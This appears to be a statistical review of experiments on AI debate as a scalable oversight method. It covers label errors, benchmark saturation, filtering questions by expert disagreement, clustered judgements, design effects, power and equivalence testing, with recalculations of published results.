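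Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of statements by hand for each topic. The false statements were tempting enough that people in the main debate condition chose them more often than the true ones. But all the false statements on a topic fit the same false general belief, so anyone who knows, for example, that supersonic airliners once carried passengers can reject the false statement in all ten pairs on that topic, whatever the debaters say.

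### Wrong labels and the accuracy ceiling

Even after strict filtering, some labels are wrong or disputable. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the story, to rate the labelled answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). The debaters gave a 3, meaning completely ambiguous, 10% of the time, and a 1 or 2 another 3% of the time. Counting each 3 as half a correct answer, Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy. Their judges reached 84% in human debates, so on this estimate nearly half of the shortfall from 100% was due to the questions.

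The true ceiling is probably higher. Michael and colleagues told judges to look for the answer the question's writer had marked correct, and a judge or debater can often guess what the writer meant even when the question is flawed. They attributed only 13% of the errors in human debates, or about three errors, to bad questions. If flawed questions had lowered the judges' accuracy by the full 7.5 points, we would expect about twelve such errors.

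A fair correction would drop every question that the debaters rated as doubtful, whatever the verdict. Dropping just those three debates would raise the reported figure from 84% to 86%, but it would remove flawed questions only where the judge went wrong and keep the ones where the judge guessed the writer's intention.

Wrong labels have less effect on comparisons between protocols. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and the judge picks the truly correct answer with probability *a*, regardless of the label, then

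measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 5% of labels are wrong, judges with true accuracies of 90% and 80% will score about 86% and 77%. The difference shrinks only from ten points to nine, so the comparison still holds. A claim that judges have nearly reached the expert baseline is less reliable, since even a perfect judge would score only 95%.

Automatic checking avoids disagreements between readers but can still mislabel answers, since a faulty program may pass every test. Elasky and colleagues used CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with extra model-written tests that let through fewer faulty programs than the original set. In the mathematics problems that Kenton and colleagues (2026) used, the label depends only on the final answer, so a critic who finds a real error in the reasoning should lose if the final answer is correct.

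### What the judge already knows

Questions about fiction prevent judges from relying on facts about the world. In 91% of the debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Yet people in Khan and colleagues' experiment chose correctly 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers.

These results are compatible. Someone with a faint hunch may report a probability near 50%, but a forced choice shows whether such hunches are usually right. A question's wording can hint at the answer, and so can a reader's sense of how stories tend to go. The 60% could also be partly luck, since it comes from only 24 questions. Hunches can also mislead. Michael and colleagues found that the incorrect side had appealed to a false intuition in 29% of the human debates that judges got wrong.

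The stories may be in a model judge's training data. QuALITY's science fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on these texts. This doesn't matter for a debater, which is given the story anyway, but a judge that has memorized the story can answer without relying on the debate.

The usual check for whether judges remember the stories is the naive baseline, in which they see only the questions. Khan and colleagues' model judges scored 48% on this test, so they showed no sign of using remembered stories there. But a model that recalls nothing from a short question might recognise the story once the debaters quote several passages from it. A stricter check would give the judge the quotations and test whether it can supply other details of the plot. Researchers who reuse the questions with newer judges need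 to repeat the check, because a result for GPT-4-Turbo doesn't show what a model with different training data remembers.

Factual questions are more prone to this problem. Kenton and colleagues (2024) hid the Wikipedia articles from judges in their BoolQ task, but acknowledged that models probably knew many of the facts already. They recommend BoolQ for quick tests of a new setup because its articles are short and its results usually follow the same patterns as those of the slower tasks.

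Removing judges' prior knowledge also removes their mistaken beliefs. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges started without strong opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate can overcome such opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and Carro and colleagues test this by including judges who start with false beliefs.

### Questions that have become too easy

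A question must be hard for the judge but not for the debaters, and which questions qualify changes as models improve. Khan and colleagues tried debates between copies of GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge, on ten public benchmarks. Debate did worse than the best way of prompting a single model on all of them except TruthfulQA. GPT-4 could already answer more than 70% of the questions in the sets they tried first, so they turned to GPQA, where it scored below 40%. On GPQA, the debaters didn't know enough to argue well, and the judge learned little from them.

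Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks for their 2026 experiments and found that most were either badly labelled or saturated, meaning that current models already scored close to the maximum. They chose CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 as the hardest they could find with single answers that a computer can check. The debaters' accuracy was 32 to 50 percentage points higher than their judges' on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but only 9 to 13 points higher on the CodeContests+ programming problems.

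Debate helped both pairs of models on the puzzles but only one of three pairs on the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of having a better critic from wider differences in capability, because one set of problems is much harder than the other.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) used their own unpublished problems, similar in style to those in a selective American mathematics competition, which left their model room to improve. Wells and colleagues used the older MATH benchmark, which their model had largely mastered before training, so they created room for improvement by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). With such a limit, some of the improvement may come from learning to reason briefly rather than learning mathematics. Unpublished problems avoid this and are less likely to appear in training data, but other researchers can't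 rerun the experiment on them.

Saturation also makes old and new results hard to compare, because a 2026 judge that scores 90% after a debate on a 2024 question set might have scored nearly as well without the debate.

### Keeping only the questions on which experts disagree

Another way to find hard questions is to select them based on models' answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models answer each question separately and kept only the questions that exactly one of them got right. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from GPQA, the broader SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in over 100 subjects. The filter left 620 cases. Each side then defends an answer that a model actually gave, so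 nobody has to write a wrong answer.

They compared debate with a method they call disagreement resolution. The two experts look for the specific point on which their arguments diverge, and after each turn either may adopt the other's answer. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table adds two simple rules for comparison:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
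| Debate | 49.2% |
| Coin toss between the experts' two answers | 50% |
| Both experts' arguments, written separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger expert's answer | 64.6% |

Most of debate's apparent 30-point gain in judge accuracy comes from the filter. The judge working alone had to choose among all the options, whereas after a debate it had to choose only between the two answers picked by strong models. Exactly one of these is correct, so a coin toss between them would do as well as the debate did. Disagreement resolution did better than debate, but on average no better than always accepting the answer from the stronger expert in each pair, which was Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 Thinking.

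To check whether the imbalance between the experts explained their result, Jiang and colleagues randomly dropped questions until each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions. Across all 12, it averaged about 59% and debate averaged about 42%. Always accepting one expert's answer would now score about 50%, so the 59% is better evidence that disagreement resolution adds something. We learn little about the judge, though, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honest, while debate is supposed to work without that assumption.

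An example shows how such a filter changes the questions. Suppose expert X gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and expert Y gets 70%.

| | Questions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 620 | No |
| Only X right | 180 | Yes |
| Only Y right | 80 | Yes |
| Neither right | 120 | No |

X is right on 69% of the 260 questions kept, and Y on 31%. This makes two fairly similar experts look very different, and Y look worse than chance. A judge who learned to favour X would score 69% without following any of the arguments.

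The results also apply to only 26% of the original questions. Suppose a supervisor accepts the experts' answer whenever they agree and holds a debate on the other 260 questions. If the judge is right in half of the debates, overall accuracy is 62% + 13% = 75%, which is worse than relying on X alone. The judge would have to be right in more than 69% of the debates to do better than X. Debate between these experts also can't correct their answers to the 120 questions that both got wrong, which may be the most dangerous ones if the experts share a mistake.

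A supervisor couldn't apply this filter, because it requires knowing the correct answers. The supervisor can see where the experts disagree without knowing them, but both experts may be wrong. If X and Y gave different wrong answers to 50 of those 120 questions, the supervisor would see 310 disagreements, and in 50 of them neither expert would be defending the correct answer.

Selecting questions on which models disagree may also raise the share of bad questions. If models disagree twice as often on ambiguous questions as on clear ones, this filter would raise the share of ambiguous questions from 5% to nearly 10%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that natural disagreements are harder to match with a well-defined correct answer. Researchers who use such a filter should report how many questions it removed and the two experts' accuracy before and after filtering.

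### How far the reading results reach

The best-known positive results for debate come from QuALITY questions on which every careful reader agreed. Filtering for agreement lets researchers measure accuracy, but it removes the questions debate is ultimately meant for, where even well-informed people may disagree or nobody knows the answer. The experiments therefore test whether a judge can recover an answer that is obvious to anyone with the text.

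Some evidence suggests the results may extend to longer texts. Michael and colleagues' judges saw only 3.5% of the story in an average human debate, so they didn't need to read most of the source. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped on other tasks with a hidden text. However, one of these tasks was a version of GPQA in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The incorrect side had to argue against a document that gave the solution, so the correct side had a far easier task than it would with a long story containing evidence for both answers.

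The evidence is weaker for questions that no text can settle. Michael and colleagues note that debate may work differently on political or ethical questions, or on questions that require extensive specialist knowledge. They add that the right answer to an ambiguous question can depend on who is asking and why. Their judges could resolve an ambiguity by guessing what the question's writer meant, but a system answering the public would have to find out what each person meant, perhaps by asking before either debater commits to an answer.

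## Why judgements are not independent

In the main human experiment by Khan and colleagues, 21 judges gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. Each judge answered nearly all the questions, each under a single protocol, so a typical judge gave about 45 judgements and a typical question received about 20. A careless judge lowers the accuracy of all 45, and misleading evidence in a question does the same to all 20. Several judges could also read the same finished debate, so one debater's mistake can lead several of them to the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that the correct side had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong.

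The 953 judgements therefore contain less information than 953 judgements by different people on different questions. The usual formulas for standard errors and p-values assume that the judgements are independent, so with data like these, both usually come out too small.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Judgements that share a judge, question, story or topic form a cluster. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between two judgements from the same cluster. When judgements are clustered by judge, a ρ of 0 means that two judgements by one judge are no more alike than judgements by two different judges. If ρ is 1, each judge is either always right or always wrong, so a second judgement from the same judge adds no information.

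Suppose average accuracy is *p*, and judges' true accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of *s*. Then

ρ = *s*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

With an average accuracy of 84% and a standard deviation of eight points across judges, ρ is 0.0064 / 0.134, or about 0.05. Even a ρ this small can mean that some judges are right about 70% of the time and others almost always.

Now suppose a judge gives *m* verdicts, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains *m* terms of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of verdicts. The variance of their average is therefore

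(σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of judgements divided by this factor, and the corrected standard error is the ordinary standard error multiplied by the factor's square root.

If we assume that ρ is 0.05 for judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the design effect would be 3.2, and the 953 judgements would be worth about 300 independent ones. If we assume that ρ is also 0.05 for questions, the combined design effect would be 4.2 and the effective sample about 230. Each extra verdict from the same judge adds less information than the one before. With ρ at 0.05, one judge's verdicts can never be worth more than 20 independent ones, however many questions that judge answers.

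Clustering can be much stronger than this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones on three tests of language models. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions share a passage of text. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
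|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less information about a model's average score.

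Miller's clustered standard error doesn't require an estimate of ρ. For every pair of answers in the same cluster, it multiplies the two answers' deviations from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. Two answers on the same side of the average increase the variance, and two on opposite sides reduce it. Miller's threefold increase comes from DROP's shared passages, although *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same question.

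A researcher still has to decide what counts as a cluster. Anthropic, where Miller works, recommends using the unit of randomisation, such as the passage. In a debate experiment, that could be the story, the judge or both.

### A significant result, recomputed

Michael and colleagues reported that judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, with a p-value of 0.04. The percentages correspond to about 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. Overall, judges were right 80.4% of the time, so the ordinary test is

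difference = 0.844 − 0.740 = 0.105

standard error = √[0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)] = 0.052

The difference is 2.03 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.04.

Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, so each judged about eight debates on average. If ρ is 0.05 and every cluster has eight judgements, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35. The standard error grows by 16%, to 0.060. The difference is then 1.74 standard errors, and the p-value rises to about 0.08.

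The true correction could be smaller, because many people judged both debates and consultancies. A judge who is good at both raises both accuracies, and this effect cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Only the part of a judge's skill that is specific to one format affects the difference.

The uncertainty could also be larger, because judgements shared stories as well as judges, and some participants judged far more debates than others. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Accuracy in the other 118 was 80%, which is six points above consultancy instead of ten. Leaving these judges out is unfair, since somebody always comes top and they may have been good at consultancy too, but it shows how much the result can depend on two people.

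Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their main test assumes judgements are independent, which isn't strictly true. In an appendix, they checked whether the story or question largely determined the verdict. If it did, verdicts on the same story would vary less than verdicts overall. They found little sign of this. The variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories for human debates, and 0.20 overall and 0.19 within stories for human consultancies.

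This check can rule out only strong clustering. If ρ were 0.05, the variance within stories would be just 5% lower than the overall variance, which is too small a difference to detect with an average of three debates per story.

They also fitted a mixed model, which estimates the effect of each format while allowing judges to differ both in general skill and in skill at each format. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained just significant, at *p* = 0.0487. The estimated variation between judges corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.03 in debate and 0.10 in consultancy, so 0.05 was a reasonable assumption. In consultancy, more than half of this variation was specific to the format, so it would not cancel out when comparing the two formats.

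The mixed model doesn't include stories or questions, and it can't correct for timing. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, after many judges had gained experience with debates. The data favour debate, but the p-values from the two calculations, 0.049 and 0.08, are both close to the usual threshold, so neither is enough to establish or refute the result.

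In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate beat consultancy with *p* = 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts, and with *p* = 0.048 when judges could interact with the models. Each judge gave about 11 verdicts per protocol. If the tests treated these verdicts as independent and the within-judge correlation ρ was 0.05, the corrected p-values would be about 0.008 and 0.11, and only the first result would still be statistically significant.

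### Methods that allow for clusters

The simplest precaution is to compare protocols on the same questions and analyse the differences. A hard question lowers accuracy under both protocols, so much of its effect cancels. If the two accuracies have standard errors *SE*_A and *SE*_B, and scores on the same question have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the difference is

√(*SE*_A² + *SE*_B² − 2*r* × *SE*_A × *SE*_B)

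With equal standard errors and *r* at 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but its own figures imply a half.)

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the paired method is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same result and checks whether the others split evenly. In the main debate condition of Carro and colleagues, debate corrected 19 people and misled 4. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. However, pairing removes only the variation that the two members of a pair share. If many pairs come from a few topics, the differences within pairs are also clustered, and the test's p-value is still too small.

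A cluster bootstrap works like the bootstrap that Khan and colleagues used for debater ratings, but researchers draw whole judges or stories at random. All the verdicts from a judge or story stay together, which preserves their correlation.

With few clusters, a cluster bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. For ten clusters of equal size, a standard 95% interval based on the bootstrap's standard error would be about 18% too narrow. Carro and colleagues used a bootstrap over ten topics when judges answered a different question after the debate, and found 58% accuracy, with an interval from 49% to 67%. Treating the 89 judges as independent gives 48% to 69%, so allowing for clusters made the interval slightly narrower. That may be chance, but ten topics are too few to tell.

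A permutation test doesn't need a standard error. Suppose a question has five verdicts after debates and five after consultancies. The researcher shuffles the labels "debate" and "consultancy" among the ten verdicts, does the same for every other question, and recalculates the difference in accuracy. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. Labels never move from one question to another, so differences in difficulty between questions can't produce a false result.

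The shuffling has to keep other clusters together too. If five people judged the same transcript, their verdicts should all share the same label, which leaves only one possible swap for that question. Carro and colleagues applied this principle to judges who discussed a debate in a chat room. They added up the changes in correct answers within each room and randomly reversed the sign of each room's total. Such a test has very little power when there are few clusters. Five rooms allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

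A mixed model can handle judges and questions together:

log-odds of a correct verdict = baseline + effect of debate + judge effect + question effect

The judge and question effects are random quantities with an average of zero, and the model estimates how widely they vary. This works well when some judges made many more judgements than others. Researchers should also let the effect of debate vary between judges, because otherwise the model treats it as the same for every judge. With only a handful of judges, the estimate of how much they vary is unreliable and may be zero, which amounts to assuming that each judge's judgements are independent.

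Guidance on small samples has become more cautious since Miller's paper. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy and counted how often each method's interval contained it. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With small clustered samples, clustered standard errors and ordinary bootstraps gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy produced intervals that contained the true value at the intended rate at every sample size.

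The main simulations favoured the Bayesian model because they generated data that matched its assumptions. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true accuracies, the model still generally did at least as well as the standard methods. They didn't test permutation tests or conventional mixed models. Their warning applies to most human debate experiments, which may have hundreds of judgements but only about 20 judges.

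### Repeated verdicts from a model

A model judge can answer the same question any number of times, but repeated answers don't add questions. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each, the variance of the average is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / *K*) / *n*

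Increasing *K* reduces only the second part. The table applies the formula to 100 questions, using Miller's example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Answers per question | Correct standard error | Standard error if every answer counts as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 3.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
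| 100 | 2.9 points | 0.5 points |

Researchers should therefore average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. If the judge doesn't reason before answering, researchers can instead use the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which removes the randomness without any repeats.

Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it give nearly the same answer every time, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a judge that would otherwise choose the correct answer 60% of the time always chooses it, and one that would choose it 40% of the time never does. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which asking each question more times can't reduce.

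Showing a judge the same debate with the answers swapped also creates a cluster. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, which matches 168 and 179 correct verdicts out of 198. Those 198 verdicts cover about 99 pairs of statements, each shown in two orders. For panels of models, the researchers used a test that kept verdicts on the same statements together, but for single judges they seem to have used the ordinary McNemar test. The p-value of 0.044 for GPT-5.2 is therefore probably too low. The study's 75,000 model decisions concern only 100 pairs of statements on ten topics.

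All the verdicts from one model also come from a single judge. This does not matter if the conclusion is only about that model. Support for a claim about weaker models in general depends on how many different models the researchers tested, and models from the same developer may share the same weaknesses.

### Training runs

When researchers compare training methods, each training run counts as one observation. Two runs of the same method can produce models with different accuracies because of random choices during training, and testing each model on more problems doesn't reduce this variation. If runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of two points, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points even with unlimited test problems.

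Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared three baseline runs with four debate runs. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven runs are labelled baseline, so a permutation test could not give a two-sided p-value below 2/35, or about 0.06, even if every debate run had beaten every baseline run. They report a probability of 0.9987 that debate had the higher peak, but this mainly describes those seven runs and is weaker evidence about what an eighth would do.

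Wells and colleagues did only one run per method, so their data can't be used to estimate the variation between runs. Comparing many checkpoints of one model, as Arnesen and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because all the checkpoints share one training history. The very small p-value for their upward trend is good evidence that judges became more accurate as that particular model trained.

### Panels of judges

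If several judges vote on a debate, the panel's decision becomes the unit of analysis. Voting can raise accuracy considerably, but it leaves fewer observations.

Khan and colleagues had four to eight human judgements on each question under each protocol, so they could calculate how panels would have voted. Weighting votes by confidence raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which means the panels got only one or two of the 47 questions wrong. To estimate the accuracy of a panel of three, for example, they averaged over every possible group of three judgements on each question. This makes the estimate smoother, but it is still based on only 47 questions.

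Voting helps less when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 88% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 98.6% of the time. Now suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Average accuracy is still 88%, but a majority of five is right only 91% of the time, because it gets about 90% of the misleading questions wrong. Here ρ for questions is about 0.42, and this correlation limits the benefit of voting as well as shrinking the effective sample.

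Repeated votes by one model share even more of their errors. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and took the majority vote, which raised accuracy by four points. More votes didn't improve it further. In consultancy, voting slightly lowered accuracy. Human panels gained more from voting, but Khan and colleagues don't know whether it mainly corrected judges' mistakes or made up for weak arguments in some of the debates.

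Carro and colleagues grouped 216 human judges into 72 panels of three, and accuracy rose more for the panels than for the individuals after the debate. By majority vote, the panels were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, a gain of 19 points. Individually, 43 judges changed to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, a net gain of 13 points.

Most of the extra gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

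3*p*² − 2*p*³

Near 50%, this formula multiplies any change in individual accuracy by about 1.5, so a 13-point gain becomes about 19 points. Voting lowers accuracy when individuals are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time, so the panels looked worse than individuals before the debate and better after it. The larger gain isn't stronger evidence that debate works. Voting also reduces the number of observations from 216 to 72, and those 72 panels share ten topics.

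Carro and colleagues found that voting did not significantly help panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. But they had instructed most of the judges on each panel to start with a true belief in half of the cases and a false belief in the other half. If the judges kept those beliefs, panels of any size would score 50%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the difference may not come from the models alone. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting without discussion in mixed panels.

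## How many judges and questions are enough

The number of judgements an experiment needs depends mostly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose judges are right with probability *p*₁ after a debate and *p*₂ after a consultancy. If all the judgements are independent, each protocol needs

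*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the extra 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of passing that threshold. For the 84% and 74% that Michael and colleagues found in human debate and consultancy, the formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.01 ≈ 256

Detecting 84% against 79% takes about 940 judgements per protocol, because halving the difference nearly quadruples the number.

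Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which gave them about 46% power to detect a ten-point gap. If the gap really is ten points, an exact repeat of their experiment would fail to detect it about half the time, so a failed replication would be weak evidence against their result.

These figures assume that the judgements are independent. With the design effect of 1.35 estimated earlier for this experiment, the number of judgements required rises from 256 to about 346, and the 46% power falls to 36%. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how models yield to false medical claims, includes a design effect for the 48 items on each medical question in its sample-size calculation and checks the power with 5,000 simulated experiments. Debate researchers could run similar simulations by generating artificial verdicts with plausible variation between judges and questions, then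 counting how often their planned test detects the effect.

Researchers will also plan for too few observations if they underestimate the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Researchers who relied on such standard errors would need about three to six times as many observations as they had calculated.

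### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A small study can reach significance only if its measured difference is large. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the difference had to be about ten points. If the true difference were five points, a study of that size would reach significance only if it overestimated the difference by chance.

The table shows the average difference that significant results would report.

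| True difference | Judgements | Power | Average difference in significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (84% and 74%) | 256 per protocol | 80% | 11 points |
| 10 points (84% and 74%) | 154 and 96 | 46% | 15 points |
| 5 points (84% and 79%) | 154 and 96 | 16% | 13 points |

The last two rows look alike if you see only the significant results, although the true difference is twice as large in one as in the other. The measured gap of 10.5 points therefore doesn't rule out a much smaller true gap. The best evidence for a gap of about ten points is that Khan and colleagues also found one, 88% against 78%, with different debaters and several times as many judgements.

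The problem is common outside debate research. *evalci* cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues, which found that many standard language test sets were too small to detect the effects that papers claimed.

### More questions or more verdicts

An experimenter with a limited budget can collect more verdicts on the same questions or add new questions. In Miller's example of repeated answers, collecting a second answer to every question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Even unlimited answers to each of 100 questions would give an average only as precise as single answers to 300 questions.

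Comparing two protocols on the same questions removes much of the variation in difficulty, but debate may still help more on some questions than on others. With *n* questions and *K* verdicts per question under each protocol, the variance of the measured difference is

(variance of the benefit between questions + 2 × variance of a verdict within a question / *K*) / *n*

Suppose the benefit of debate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, and verdicts on the same question have a variance of 0.12.

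| Questions | Verdicts per question and protocol | Total verdicts per protocol | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 10 | 470 | 3.1 points |
| 47 | 20 | 940 | 2.7 points |
| 94 | 5 | 470 | 2.7 points |
| 470 | 1 | 470 | 2.4 points |

Spreading 470 verdicts over twice as many questions improves precision as much as collecting another 470 on the original ones.

New questions take more work than new verdicts because someone has to read another story and hold another debate. Michael and colleagues drew several questions from each story to save their debaters' reading time, but this produced clustered data. Adding questions also does little to address differences between judges. With 500 questions and five judges, we would still learn little about judges in general. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined the best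 balance between raters and items. On one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items.

### What a "medium" effect means in accuracy points

Carro and colleagues calculated their sample size before collecting data. Their design had ten cells, because each of the five conditions included judges with true general beliefs about the topic and judges with false ones. Assuming a medium effect (*f* = 0.25), they found that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 per cell, for 80% power.

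The quantity *f* is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. When about half of the answers are right, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 points, so *f* = 0.25 corresponds to effects with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With two protocols, one would be 12.5 points above their average and the other 12.5 below, a difference of 25 points. That is two and a half times the gap between debate and consultancy in either of the earlier human experiments.

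Carro and colleagues did the calculation for a more demanding target, the interaction between condition and prior belief. The two interact if the accuracy gap between judges with true beliefs and judges with false beliefs differs across conditions. With *f* = 0.25, the gaps in the five conditions would have a standard deviation of 25 points. They could be −10, 7, 25, 43 and 60 points, for example. The actual gaps in the final answers were 24, 26, 23, 23 and 29 points.

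The assumption was therefore unrealistic for the interaction and too optimistic for the comparison between protocols. Carro and colleagues partly made up for it by keeping 507 people, more than twice their minimum. But the main debate and consultancy conditions had only 92 and 80 judges, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 21 percentage points. With that many judges, the study had about 26% power to detect a difference between 60% and 50%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 385 judges per condition.

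Comparing each judge's answers before and after a debate takes fewer people than comparing separate groups, because each judge serves as their own comparison. Across the three groups that answered the same question twice, about a quarter of judges changed their answer, with a net gain of ten percentage points. Detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 186 judges. The main debate condition had half that many, which gave it about 50% power. If the true gain was ten points, a significant result in a condition that small would be expected to show a gain of roughly 16 points, as this one did.

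### No significant difference is not equality

In Carro and colleagues' study, one group answered a different question on the same topic after the debate. Judges who answered the debated question ended 0.8 points less accurate than that group (95% interval −15.0 to +13.3). The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit transfers.

The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. It includes the possibility that judges who answered the other question were 13 points less accurate than those who answered the debated one, which would cancel most of the gain in the main condition. The data are compatible with anything from almost no transfer to complete transfer. A non-significant difference shouldn't count as evidence of equality, because recruiting fewer people makes that result more likely even when there is a real difference.

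Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. With the usual 5% threshold for each direction, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

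A margin of five points would be reasonable here, since it is half of the estimated ten-point gain from debate. The 90% interval runs from about −13 to +11 points, well outside that margin, so the test fails to show equivalence. If the two accuracies were truly equal, showing equivalence within five points with 80% power would take about 1,670 judges per condition, and the experiment had 92 and 89. A one-sided test of whether the benefit shrinks on the other question would need about 1,200 per condition.

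Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the data, because afterwards they could choose one wide enough to pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't report a difference where none exists. A debate experiment could include a similar check by randomly splitting the judges of one protocol into two groups and comparing them.

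Elasky and colleagues handled their two null results more carefully. They had 80% power to detect a macro-F1 gain of about 0.03 for the gpt-oss pair and 0.05 for the smaller Qwen pair, or about 2.8 standard errors in each case. They therefore described the results as showing no gain larger than about three to five points, and stated that they had not shown that the effect was zero.

The confidence intervals are more informative than the power calculation because they depend on what the experiment found. The interval was −0.009 to 0.037 for gpt-oss and −0.034 to 0.031 for the smaller Qwen pair. Both pairs would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 if the researchers had chosen one beforehand. These null results are useful because the intervals exclude gains close to the 0.14 to 0.16 found in the other three pairs.

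The estimates were precise because there were nearly 1,000 programming problems and both protocols were tested on the same ones. With only 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the intervals were much wider, from 0.061 to 0.227 for the Gemini pair and from 0.062 to 0.258 for the Opus pair. By the same rule, the smallest reliably detectable gains on the puzzles were about 0.12 and 0.14. The measured gains were only slightly larger, so they may be somewhat overstated, and a non-significant result on the puzzles would have been only weak evidence against a gain.

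### Trial experiments and held-out questions

Before their main human test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with 16 or 32 questions each. Across these experiments, they changed the debater model, the prompts, the number of drafts, the model that chose between drafts and the word limits. After the main test, they ran two more experiments, one for the naive baseline and one with weaker debaters.

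Trying several setups is sensible, but the winning setup's results are biased upwards. Suppose seven setups are equally good, and each one's measured lead over consultancy has a standard error of five points. On average, the setup with the largest measured lead will look about seven points better than it is, purely by chance.

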